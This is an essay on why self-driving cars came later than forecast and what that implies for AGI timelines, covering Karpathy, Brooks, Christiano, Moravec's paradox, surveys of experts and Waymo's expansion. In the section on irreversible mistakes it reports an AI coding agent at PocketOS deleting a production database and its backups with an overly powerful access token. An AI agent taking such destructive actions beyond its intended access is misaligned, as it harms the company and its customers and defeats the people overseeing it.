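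Evidence against Karpathy's forecast soon appeared, at least in programming. In the October interview he said that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) "just don't work". The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reported that in November he was still writing about 80% of his code by hand, and that by December agents were doing 80% and he was editing the rest. In February, Willison (2026) quoted Karpathy as saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

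A change that large within weeks doesn't look like progress at a constant speed, but it doesn't clearly refute Karpathy's argument about nines, which concerned systems that run with nobody checking. He was still directing the agents and correcting their work, much as an alert driver supervises a Level 2 car. Steady improvement can also feel sudden to a user once supervising the machine takes less effort than doing the job. The episode does show that AI can become very useful in a field long before it is reliable enough to work there alone, and that someone with Karpathy's experience could misjudge by years when it would become that useful.

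He has since applied the lesson more narrowly. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Sarah Guo, in *Andrej Karpathy on code agents autoresearch and the loopy era of AI*, that self-driving was "the first robotics application", and that physical work would lag behind digital work because matter is much harder to manipulate than information. He had conceded part of this to Patel in October, and people who think the delay was specific to driving start from the same argument.

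It is still unclear how far this slow progress extends beyond robots. The podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) listed the gap between clean tasks and messy real-world work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. He reported in July that researchers were trying to measure the gap with methods such as putting AI managers in charge of a real café and shop and leaving them to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

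### Driving as a lower bound

Rodney Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, reached a conclusion about AGI in 2019 without any theory of reliability. His argument has two premises:

1. An AI with human-level general intelligence could, among other things, drive a car as well as a person can.
2. Cars that drive themselves anywhere (Level 5) are 30 to 50 years away.

It follows that AGI is at least 30 to 50 years away. When readers objected that cities might rebuild their roads to suit driverless cars, Brooks replied that this was irrelevant. He was claiming only that general intelligence includes the ability to drive, so it can't arrive before machines can drive.

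The estimate of 30 to 50 years came from Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project and then ran Aurora. He had said that driverless cars would be "slowly integrated" onto the roads over that period. One of Brooks's readers pointed to another interview from the same spring, in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years and then a phase-in over 30 to 50. Brooks insisted that Urmson meant Level 5. The reader seems to have the stronger argument, because both quotations describe how long driverless cars would take to spread. A technology can exist for decades before it has spread everywhere, and the same might be true of AGI.

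The second premise has a deeper problem. Brooks is right that AGI can't come before the ability to drive, so anyone who is sure that Level 5 is decades away must think the same of AGI. But by the same logic, someone who expects AGI in ten years should also expect Level 5 in about ten years, since the AGI could do the driving. Engineers who estimate when specialised driving software will be good enough normally leave out that possibility, so using their estimates as proof that AGI won't arrive in the meantime assumes the conclusion. The delay so far, by itself, implies only that AGI has not arrived yet.

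Brooks also claimed more than his premises allow. He called a group of experts "wildly optimistic", though their average forecast for AGI was 2099, well beyond the end of Urmson's range. That verdict depends on a further premise, that driving is a "very low bound" and general intelligence is much harder. By then, his own forecast for AGI was 2300.

That extra premise is doubtful if AI can excel at science while driving poorly. Brooks's argument still holds by definition, because a system that makes discoveries but can't drive lacks a human ability and so isn't AGI in his sense. But he wanted to draw the practical conclusion that AGI was too distant for anyone to say sensible things about its dangers. An AI that did most of the world's research and engineering could be very useful or very dangerous even if it couldn't drive.

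Christiano thinks this order of events is quite possible. Evolution has made humans extremely good at perceiving the world and reacting to it quickly, so driving might be at least as hard for a machine as being an engineer or scientist. The general observation is called *Moravec's paradox*, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who noted that it is easier to get computers to do well on intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement skills of a one-year-old.

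Mitchell uses the same paradox to explain why experts underestimated the difficulty of tasks like driving. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Noticing that a child is about to step off the kerb takes less than a second, but it relies on what Moravec called a billion years of evolved experience. If human reflexes are hard to automate and human intellectual feats are comparatively easy, then slow progress in driving is a poor guide to progress in mathematics or programming. This makes Mitchell's paper awkward support for the view that reliability comes slowly everywhere. Her examples of technologies that had proved harder than expected were self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions. Conversational companions, the only one of the three that doesn't need a body, came soonest,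 with ChatGPT appearing the year after her paper.

### Weaker versions, and other grounds

Some writers treat driving as a warning sign instead of a strict bound. *New article from Oren Etzioni* reports that the AI researcher compared fully self-driving cars and AI doctors to canaries in a coal mine, because they would show that AGI was approaching. Self-driving cars can give useful warning only if specialised software masters driving before general AI arrives.

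In *If AGI is imminent, why can’t I hail a robotaxi?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bouchard (2023) asked how likely it is that Level 5 driving would still be unsolved in 2023 if AGI were going to arrive by 2030 or 2035. Bouchard expected driving to be an early and relatively easy success on the way to general AI, and so took the lack of Level 5 cars as a reason to doubt such short forecasts. One reply was that people in San Francisco, Phoenix and several Chinese cities could already hail a robotaxi. This answers the question in the title, but Bouchard’s argument was about cars that can drive anywhere.

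How much Level 5's absence should matter depends on how surprising it is. Someone might otherwise give AGI by 2035 a 30% chance, and think Level 5 had only a 5% chance of arriving by 2023 if AGI comes later than 2035. If they think Level 5 had a 50% chance of arriving by 2023 if AGI comes by 2035, its absence should lower their 30% to about 18%. If they put that chance at 20%, their forecast should fall only to about 27%. Bouchard conceded that driving might itself be close to an AGI-level problem, and that the small computer in a car might have held it back. Either would make the absence less surprising. This seems the most defensible way to draw a conclusion about AGI from driving, but it only moderately adjusts a forecast that has to be made on other grounds.

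The people who do expect AGI to take a long time generally have other reasons. Karpathy based his ten-year estimate largely on abilities he thought the models lacked, such as continuing to learn after training, and he admitted to Patel that the number was partly an intuition. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives a 0.4% chance of AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer had predicted in 2016 that unusual situations would keep Level 4 cars off the market past 2021, but the paper's estimate doesn't rest mainly on driving. It is the product of the probabilities of ten conditions, including cheap enough computing (16%), enough new chips and power stations (46%) and no derailment by war (70%). Good, affordable robots are another of the ten, at 60%, and without that condition the total would still be below 1%.

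## The case that the delay is particular to driving

Christiano lost his bets on robotaxis, but he doesn't think the loss is much evidence about the rest of AI. His main reason is that driving, unlike most jobs, depends heavily on vigilance. Most minutes at the wheel are easy, and a driver mainly has to avoid mistakes in the few that aren't. A driver makes a long series of snap judgements and can't check any of them first, whereas a programmer can think a problem over, write tests and fix whatever fails before anyone uses the program. Christiano adds that in many other jobs, exceptional moments matter more as opportunities than as dangers.

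Checking helps so much because it multiplies reliability. If a programmer makes an error with probability *p*, and tests catch a share *c* of the errors, the rate of errors that reach users is

*p* × (1 − *c*).

If one program in 100 is faulty and tests catch 99% of faults, only one program in 10,000 is released with a fault. Testing then raises reliability from 99% to 99.99%, probably with much less work than making the programmer a hundred times more careful. The weakness in this calculation is that a programmer who overlooks a danger will often fail to write a test for it too.

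Christiano also objects to generalising from one example. His objection is stronger because people picked this example after it had gone badly. In 2016 a computer beat one of the world's best Go players, years before most experts expected it, and anyone who generalised from Go would have concluded that AI advances faster than predicted. But the argument that driving is a special case has a similar weakness, because every late technology has peculiarities and it is easy to pick some afterwards and call them the cause. Each feature that supposedly sets driving apart therefore needs checking to see whether other work lacks it.

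### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A driving error can kill a stranger in a second, and that can't be undone. Most software errors do less harm because a company can go back to an earlier version of the program or restore its data from a backup.

Software mistakes are sometimes hard to undo. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an accident at PocketOS, which runs a management platform for rental businesses. An AI agent doing a routine task deleted the company's live data and backups, causing a 30-hour outage. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, the agent was trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials and used an access token that was more powerful than the company had realised. The Verge also reported that PocketOS eventually recovered the data, and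 warned that some of the details came from the chatbot's own account.

So a software error can destroy the usual means of undoing it, although in this case the damage was mostly temporary. A leak of personal data is closer to a car crash, since nobody can make the data secret again. Driving seems to differ from office work mainly in how often the danger arises. A moving car is nearly always within seconds of doing permanent harm. In an office, only some actions are hard to reverse, such as deleting, publishing or paying, and a company can require a person to approve those.

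### No time to think and nowhere to wait

*Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, a 2023 research review, puts a driving system's available response time at about a tenth of a second. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 1.3 metres in that time. If the software took three seconds to answer, as a chatbot easily might, the car would travel 40 metres.

A collision in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 shows how little anyone outside the car can do. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, a nine-year-old girl hurried into the road between two stopped vehicles near a school. An empty Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. After the collision, a remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and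 later directed the car to the kerb.

Waymo said the car had slowed to under 6 miles per hour before it touched the child, and that in its computer model an attentive human would have hit her at about 14. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) also reported that regulators planned to examine whether the car had been cautious enough for a school zone. Quick reactions are only part of safe driving, since a driver who slows down in advance needs them less.

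Driving software does get some checking. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard system that tests every planned path against the laws of physics and of traffic. But this check has to finish almost immediately, while a programmer's tests can run all night. It also presumably can't protect a pedestrian whom the sensors have missed.

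Most office software can also stop and wait for an answer, whereas a car that stops in traffic becomes an obstacle. In December 2025 a power cut disabled traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. A commentator at Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. A thousand AI agents in an office could overwhelm their supervisors in the same way, but the backlog would not block emergency vehicles.

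### People who react to the machine

Recorded traffic is a poor test of self-driving software because real road users respond to what the car does. If the software brakes a second earlier than the car that made the recording, the recorded car behind keeps to its recorded path and drives straight through the simulated car. Waymo therefore uses simulations in which the surrounding traffic reacts.

This difficulty is real, but it also arises in selling, teaching and negotiating. It is worse in computer security, because attackers search for the case the defenders forgot, whereas most drivers are trying not to hit anyone.

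### The computer in the car

A self-driving car has to carry its computer and power it from the battery or engine, whereas a chatbot runs in a data centre whose owner can add more chips. *Exploring the Design Space of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks at Large Scale* (2016) reports that the computers in one university's experimental car used up to 3,500 watts. A resting human body uses about 60 watts, a fifth of it in the brain. *Computing Systems for Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports 500 watts for one commercial computer. Sensors and other equipment brought the total to more than 1,000 watts, and a duplicate system for safety could bring it to nearly 2,000.

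That is less of a problem than it sounds, because moving a car takes far more power than controlling it. *Automation is no barrier to light vehicle electrification* (2019) calculated that an extra 100 watts for sensors and communications would shorten an electric car's range by only 1%. At that rate, even the 2,000-watt system would shorten the range by somewhat less than a fifth. Private buyers would dislike that, but a taxi company could accept it. Power consumption therefore doesn't explain much of the delay in robotaxis.

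The speed of a car's memory can be a tighter limit. To run a neural network, a chip has to read the network's parameters, the numbers that training has set, from memory. If it reads all of them afresh in each cycle, then roughly

largest network = memory bandwidth ÷ cycles per second,

where bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can read each second. A computer that reads 80 gigabytes a second and runs ten cycles a second can use a network of at most 8 gigabytes. With an eighth of the bandwidth, the limit falls to 1 gigabyte.

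Tesla ran into this problem when it chose its third-generation computer before anyone knew how large a network self-driving would need. It fitted that computer from 2019 to early 2023, according to Quartz (2026), and charged up to $15,000 for software that was supposed to make the cars drive themselves one day. In April 2026, Musk admitted that cars with this computer could not drive unsupervised. He explained that it had only an eighth of its successor's memory bandwidth (Electrek, 2026).

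Waymo works around the limit on the car's computer by training large "teacher" models and then training smaller "student" models to reproduce what the teachers do, a method called *distillation*. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that only the students go into the car because the teachers are too big. The limit on the computer is one of the clearest differences between driving and office work, but it matters most to a company that wants to upgrade millions of cars it has already sold.

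### General knowledge

Early self-driving software contained information about lanes and cyclists but very little about the rest of the world. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead, with a clear lane beside it. Software that checks only for free space would keep going. A model built on Gemini, Google's general AI model, can recognise the fire as a reason to turn round or take another route.

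If the lack of such knowledge caused much of the delay, as Patel suggested to Karpathy, self-driving cars were slow to arrive partly because engineers started work on them before large general models existed. This may be the most hopeful reason to expect faster progress elsewhere, because it would apply even to jobs that resemble driving in every other way.

The history of robotaxis supports it only in part. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so a service in one suburban area evidently didn't need a large language model. Even in 2026, Waymo found that models that combine vision and language were "too slow for real-time control" and poor at judging space. It uses them to advise a faster system. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports similar trouble with EMMA, a research model that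 Waymo built on Gemini to plan driving directly from camera images. EMMA reasoned poorly about space and needed a lot of computing.

Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that better AI alone would not be enough, since even the best models "hallucinate", or make things up. Waymo has an interest in saying so, because a shortcut would reduce the value of its long head start. Still, its account suggests that general knowledge helps with strange situations, but that much of the ordinary work of driving has to be done separately.

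### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox, that seeing and moving can be harder for machines than intellectual work, is directly relevant to driving. Moravec's explanation was that evolution has had far less time to refine abstract thought, which may be less than 100,000 years old, than perception and movement. We underestimate the difficulty of these older skills because nearly everyone has mastered them.

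Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, refined the explanation by adding that for an old skill to be hard for computers, it must also have made a large difference to survival or reproduction, so that natural selection strongly favored improvements. Age alone isn't enough, because communication is old too, and computers exchange data much faster than people do.

His argument starts from an estimate that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations a second, about as many as one high-end AI chip of the time. The best AI systems already use at least as much computing as the brain, and they learn from far more data. So where people still do better, the brain must be using better methods, which evolution is most likely to have found for perception and movement.

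Erdil also suggests a rough way to predict which tasks machines will master first, which is to compare the best people at a task with average people who have trained for equally long. If the gap is large, evolution has probably done little to perfect the skill, so machines should catch up sooner. One mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another, whereas most experienced drivers are about equally good by comparison. By this test, AI should master mathematics and programming before driving. Although people have driven cars for little more than a century, learners need only some dozens of hours of practice because they already have many years' experience of seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do.

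In December 2024 Erdil predicted that AI would automate much of mathematics and software engineering before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. Two years later, AI has advanced much further in mathematics and programming than in plumbing, so his predicted order has held so far.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox is neither true nor useful. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers take little interest in tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, or hopeless for both, such as predicting share prices. The remaining tasks are bound to make it look as if what is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. He also notes that people used to cite computer vision as an example of a task that is easy for humans but hard for machines,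 until it improved dramatically in about 2012.

Narayanan's alternative explanation is that AI does well at tasks like chess, which have fixed rules and answers that can be checked immediately, and less well at tasks like legal argument, which have neither. He wrote in January 2026 that AI was still far from replacing experts in open-ended work such as scientific research. That already looks too pessimistic for mathematics, but a computer can check answers more easily in mathematics than in any other science, so progress there fits his explanation as well as it fits Moravec's.

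His point about selection is a good reason not to treat the paradox as a law. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that driving is harder for machines than programming, which anyone can check by comparing the two tasks. The timing of the delay is a bigger problem for that claim. The breakthrough in computer vision came before most of the promises about self-driving cars and helped inspire them, yet the cars were still late. If perception had been the only hard part, they should have arrived soon after the breakthrough. Engineers still had to make the software predict other people's movements and handle scenes it had rarely or never encountered. Those problems fit Narayanan's explanation better, since driving has no fixed set of situations and a dangerous manoeuvre may not cause a crash for years.

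### What Karpathy conceded

Patel raised several of these differences in his interview with Karpathy. Karpathy maintained that serious software is like driving in how much harm a mistake can do.

Karpathy conceded more about the physical differences. Patel guessed that driving models had only tens of millions of parameters because they had to respond so quickly, a constraint that office work mostly lacks. Karpathy thought this "roughly right", though he expected some limits on speed in office work too, because an enormous number of users will need computing. Patel also observed that serving one more customer with a language model costs far less than building one more car. Karpathy agreed that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world", and said he expected companies to adopt purely digital AI much faster.

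He still had doubts about general knowledge, but he also made a point that supports Patel's view. A driving system has a single purpose, which may make it harder to build than an ability that emerges from training a general model at scale.

Karpathy also objected to calling the delay a decade, because he thinks it isn't over. He won't count self-driving as finished until it is so widespread that people no longer need a driving licence. He said remote staff meant that "we haven't actually removed the person", though he admitted he didn't know how Waymo's system worked. Zvi thought this standard was too strict for a service that already worked well. The choice of standard changes how long the delay appears, but not the reasons for it.

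### Physical tasks and costly errors

By the end of the exchange, Karpathy had accepted that physical work is slower to automate, but still maintained that the risk of serious errors slows the automation of digital work. These explanations of the delay lead to different forecasts. If driving was slow to automate because it is physical, programming and research should not face the same delay, but if it was slow because one error can be catastrophic, much of programming should be slow too. Robotaxis have both properties, so their history can't show which explanation is right, and other tasks distinguish between the two better.

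| Task | Physical? | Can one error be catastrophic? | Is there time to check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | Yes | Yes | Hardly any |
| Performing surgery | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Flying an airliner at cruising height | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Folding laundry | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reading a medical scan | No | Yes | Usually |
| Writing security-critical code | No | Yes | Yes, before release |
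| Writing a hobby program | No | No | Yes |

Medicine contains both kinds of task, since a patient can die because a doctor misread a scan or because a surgeon's hand slipped. Erdil expects surgeons to keep their jobs longer than programmers because surgery takes dexterity, and the same reasoning suggests that machines should learn to read scans before they learn to perform surgery. Karpathy, in Zvi's summary, expects many jobs to go through a stage where AI does 80% of the work and passes the other 20% to people. Radiologists could work that way because most scans can wait for a second opinion, but a car can't wait for a person to handle its hardest emergencies.

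Aviation fits neither explanation well. Flying is physical and a mistake can kill hundreds of people, yet autopilots have handled most of a typical airline flight for decades, and some airliners have been able to land themselves since the 1960s. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen only about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers could aim for that partly because the sky is nearly empty, air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, and two pilots are on hand for the unexpected. A city street has none of these advantages. So physical work and dangerous errors need not delay automation for long when the surroundings are simple enough.

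Security-critical code is the most useful test for forecasts about AI, because its errors can do serious harm but the work isn't physical. If harmful errors were enough to cause a delay like the one in driving, companies would have kept AI away from important software until it was extremely reliable, but many didn't. Fortune (2026) reported in March that companies were pushing engineers to produce more and more code with AI, often without proper oversight, and that the errors were accumulating.

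Amazon became the best-known case, though the facts are in dispute. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* described an internal briefing that linked AI-assisted changes to a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning each had wide effects. The article said junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior colleague to approve such changes. Amazon told Fortune that only one of the incidents involved AI, that none involved code written by AI, and that it had no such approval rule.

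Whichever account is right, the risk of serious errors did not keep AI out of commercial software for a decade. Companies could start using it early because a person could review the code before customers depended on it. That risk could still delay the release of important code that no human has checked, but even then a company can spend weeks testing the code and release it to a few users first.

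## Whether informed forecasters shared the companies' optimism

Christiano disputes an assumption behind both readings of the delay, that well-informed people expected self-driving cars much sooner than they came. In early 2016 he offered even odds that people would be able to hail a robotaxi in ten US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets, because nearly everyone he talked to thought the chance was below half. Three of them worked on self-driving cars and thought even odds were crazy. In his view, the reputation for wild optimism comes from vague headlines, Elon Musk's statements and the high valuations of self-driving companies, which can be sensible even when success is unlikely.

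If he is right, the missed dates are better evidence about press releases than about how well people can forecast AI. But his acquaintances were a small sample, and he was describing their opinions seven years later. Forecasts published at the time are a better check.

### Dates in the research literature

Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues, in *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, searched four databases for American or worldwide forecasts published between 1990 and September 2022. They found 100 articles that gave dates for self-driving passenger cars, but most had copied their dates from other sources. The team traced the copied dates back and ended up with 67 original forecasts from 43 sources, mainly research organisations and government agencies. Someone reading this literature in 2018 could easily have thought that many forecasters agreed when the articles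 were repeating the same forecasts.

The team also collected 36 company forecasts from newspapers and press releases, though less systematically. The median forecast was four years away for companies and six years away for the research sources. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that companies had a financial interest in predicting early dates, while outsiders lacked up-to-date information and relied on the history of products such as smartphones.

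The gap looks different once the forecasts are separated by what they were about. These are the median waits for cars that people could buy or hire:

| Source and subject | Forecasts | Median wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| Research sources, Level 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Research sources, Level 4 or 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Research sources, Level 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Companies, cars for private buyers | 20 | 4.5 |
| Companies, taxis and deliveries | 10 | 3.5 |

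The research forecasts look more cautious than the companies' largely because some of them were for Level 5. Those for Level 4 gave dates nearly as early as the companies' forecasts did. The samples are small and the company rows mix several levels, so a difference of a year means little, but the table doesn't show that researchers were clearly more cautious than the industry.

Researchers took the difference between Level 4 and Level 5 seriously in their forecasts. A typical Level 4 forecast made in 2016 predicted 2021, soon after Waymo opened its driverless service in part of the Phoenix area. A typical Level 5 forecast from the same year predicted 2029, and no research source expected Level 5 cars to be available to buy or hire in less than eight years. The popular expectation of a car that would go anywhere by 2020 did not come from this literature.

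Agrawal and colleagues marked 23 of the 36 company forecasts as missed, and nearly all of the others were not yet due. Their conclusion that nobody's deployment forecast had come true by September 2022 is harsher than these data support. One of the 23 was arguably correct. In 2015 Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, expected self-driving cars to be available in predefined areas by 2020, though not necessarily from Ford, and Waymo's Phoenix service fits that description. Fields went wrong a year later, when he promised that Ford itself would build such cars in high volume.

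In the research forecasts, the median for when Level 4 technology would work was 6.5 years, but the median for when people could buy or hire it was 5. This would put the cars on sale a year and a half before they worked. The team attributes the discrepancy to the more cautious forecasters declining to give a sales date. Only two sources gave a date for the technology, so it may be chance. But this kind of omission probably affects many collections of forecasts, because people who think a product is far off have less reason to publish a date for it.

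### The forecasts of how many cars

Researchers were most wrong about how common the cars would become. Most of the market-share forecasts in the review expected automated cars, nearly always Level 4 or 5, to make up about 10 to 25% of all vehicles by 2030 and more than half by 2050. In 2017, however, Arbib and Seba expected Level 5 cars to account for 95% of driving by 2031.

The United States has roughly 260 million cars, so even 10%, the bottom of the range, would be 26 million fully autonomous cars. Waymo had about 3,000 in 2026. Americans buy around 16 million new cars a year, so about four in ten of those sold from 2027 to 2030 would have to be fully autonomous to reach 26 million, and no carmaker sells such a car yet.

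Researchers predicted the arrival of the first self-driving service somewhat better than the companies did, but they were about as wrong about how fast it would spread. They had no shares to sell, so financial interest can't fully explain the error they shared with the companies.

### Panels and polls

Unlike published forecasts, surveys include people who would never have volunteered a date. In about 2014, Steven Underwood of the University of Michigan surveyed a panel made up mainly of engineers and researchers from the car industry. He used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own.

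According to Underwood's *Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems*, the panel broadly agreed that automated freeway driving and shuttles for pedestrian zones would arrive within five years, or by about 2019. Highly automated driving in cities would take about ten years. A taxi that could travel to most places with no human on board would take at least fifteen, or until about 2030. The experts agreed much less on the last two forecasts.

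These specialists clearly did not expect driverless taxis everywhere by 2020. They were too pessimistic by about nine years if a taxi service in part of one city counts, but their date could still prove too early if "most places" is taken literally.

The panel also got the order wrong. Freeways have no pedestrians or junctions, so the panel expected them to come first and taxis last. Waymo offered driverless taxi rides on ordinary streets in 2020, but at the end of 2025 it was still limiting freeway trips around San Francisco to customers who had signed up for them, as Brooks reported. Brooks (2026) reports in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Waymo pulled back from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. A taxi company can begin on slow streets, where the car can nearly always stop. A car at 65 miles per hour carries almost seven times the energy it does at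 25, so a rare mistake does more damage. The panel seems to have ranked the settings by how complicated they were and given less weight to how much harm an error could do.

Underwood also helped survey specialists at the Automated Vehicles Symposium in San Francisco in 2014. One question was when they would trust a fully robotic car to take their children to school. More than half answered 2030 or later, and about one in ten answered never. Trusting such a car with one's children is a higher bar than expecting it to exist, but people who thought the technology was nearly finished would hardly have answered that way.

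The public was more hopeful. *When will most cars be able to drive fully automatically?* (Bazilinskyy et al., 2019) reports answers to that question from 18,970 people in 128 countries, who were asked about their own country between 2014 and 2019. The median answer was 2030, compared with 2040 among people at a technical university who answered the same question. Respondents who had heard of Google's car or Tesla's Autopilot tended to name earlier years. Headlines may have raised their expectations, but people who already liked the technology may also have followed the news about it.

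In the surveys from 2014 to 2016, 15 to 22% of the public expected most cars to drive themselves by 2020. By 2018, that share had fallen to between 3 and 5%. Only a minority held this belief even at the height of the excitement, although people now remember it as universal.

Predicting that half of American cars would drive themselves by 2030 was much bolder than it sounds. Replacing half the fleet takes roughly eight years, so every new car sold from about 2022 would have to be self-driving. Someone who answered 2030 was in effect agreeing with the carmakers' predictions for 2021. Most respondents presumably didn't do this calculation, which may be why a forecast of rapid change seemed moderate.

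*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2018) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Their median forecast was that machines would be able to do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply than people by 2027. Respondents were told to consider when this would be feasible and to ignore how quickly companies would adopt it. In 2025, the trucking company Aurora made its first driverless commercial trips, between Dallas and Houston. Doing the whole job more cheaply than people is much harder than driving one motorway route, so 2027 now looks early, though probably not absurdly so.

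McKinsey surveyed industry leaders in 2021, 2023 and 2025. In 2023, their expected dates were two to three years later than in 2021, and they expected robotaxis to reach large scale by 2030. Since only two years had passed between the surveys, the milestones were no closer than before. The dates slipped again in 2025. These respondents had better information than almost anyone and had already seen the first promises fail, yet they kept giving dates that they later pushed back. The dates slipped while Waymo was adding cities, which suggests that respondents may have meant something different by "large scale" in each survey.

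| Who answered, and when | What they were asked to date | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly car-industry specialists, about 2014 | A taxi that goes most places with nobody on board | About 2030 or later |
| Symposium attendees, 2014 | Trusting a robotic car with their children | 2030 or later |
| 18,970 members of the public, 2014 to 2019 | Most cars in their country can drive themselves | 2030 |
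| 352 machine-learning researchers, 2016 | Machines can do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply | 2027 |
| Industry leaders, 2023 | Robotaxis at large scale | 2030 |

The answers are suspiciously close together given how much the questions differ. The first self-driving taxi that can go most places should arrive many years before most private cars can drive themselves, yet the answer to both questions was about 2030. Perhaps many people just felt that self-driving cars were some way off and picked a round number.

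Grace and colleagues found stronger evidence that wording matters. They asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 45 years. They asked others when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, and the median was 122 years, though the two events are nearly the same. When they repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 respondents, the medians were still 69 years apart. A difference of five or ten years between two surveys about cars is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in expectations.

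### Christiano's bets and the tenth city

People who bet have to say what would count as being wrong, although this bet still left some room for argument. Christiano gave his side a 60% chance in April 2016, then lowered it to 50–60% in mid-2017 and to under 50% by 2018. When the deadline passed, he thought only Phoenix clearly qualified.

In a comment under his 2023 essay, he made a new forecast of when the public would be able to hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. His median was two and a half years from then, at the end of January 2026. He had first written two years but changed it within a minute of posting, a sign of how little confidence the number deserved.

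The date Waymo reached ten cities depends on whether invitation-only service counts. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Waymo expanded from six metropolitan areas to ten on 24 February 2026 by adding Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. According to Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026), only people with an invitation could ride in the four new areas at first. Orlando is also not among the 50 largest cities, but San Jose is, and Waymo's San Francisco Bay service already covered it.

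If a city counts only once anyone can get a ride there, the date is later. Waymo's *Florida's New Way to Ride* (2026) reports that Miami and Orlando opened to everyone in April. Dallas followed on 4 August, according to *From the road* (2026), a series of short announcements by Waymo. Waymo fully opened Houston on 20 August, then San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October. With Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, that makes at least ten cities, even without Orlando and Tampa.

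The tenth may have come a few weeks sooner. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, put Waymo's total at 14 in early September, two more than are named here. One of the two is Denver, where Waymo was still admitting riders gradually, but the other may already have been open to everyone. Austin and Atlanta are slightly doubtful in any count because passengers there book through Uber and may get a human driver.

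| Standard for "ten cities" | Date reached | Lateness against the 2016 bet | Lateness against the 2023 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some members of the public can ride | 24 February 2026 | About 2 years 7 months | About 1 month |
| Anyone can ride | 14 October 2026 at the latest | About 3 years 2 months | About 8 months |

Counting from 2016, the event took between a third and a half longer than the bet allowed. This slightly understates his error, because he gave the event a 60% chance by the deadline, which puts his median a little earlier. The 2023 forecast was much better, but it was also much easier to make because the technology already existed and the main uncertainty was how fast companies would expand.

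The dozen lost bets all depended on the same event, so they amount to one mistake, and someone who says 60% should expect to be wrong four times in ten. Christiano thinks that with the same evidence he should have said 30 to 40%, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. One outcome can't show whether he is right. A forecast of 10% would have scored better on this question, but the service missed the deadline for reaching ten cities by only about three years, so the industry might have met it with somewhat better luck.

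The bets show that he easily found informed people to take the other side. Sceptics would have been harder to find if everyone had shared the belief. But betting selects for disagreement, because people who agreed with him had no reason to bet. He remembers them as rare but has no count of them.

### Brooks's predictions from 2018

Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 because he thought expectations had become irrational. Most of them give only the earliest year in which something could happen. Brooks (2020), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, repeated the list, and his scorecards have tracked it since. These are the predictions about self-driving, without the ones about electric and flying cars:

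| Prediction | No earlier than | What has happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A freeway lane only for cars in driverless mode | 2021 | None | Right |
| Such a lane where the cars communicate and drive closer together | 2024 | None | Right |
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on hours and weather | 2021 or 2022 | Phoenix suburbs in October 2020, San Francisco in June 2022 | Right, or slightly too pessimistic |
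| Such services in ten major US cities | 2025 | Reached in 2026 | Right |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | 14 cities in September 2026 | Almost certainly right |
| Driverless delivery vehicles in a small part of a major US city | 2023 | Nuro began delivering pizzas to selected customers in Houston in 2021 | Probably too pessimistic |
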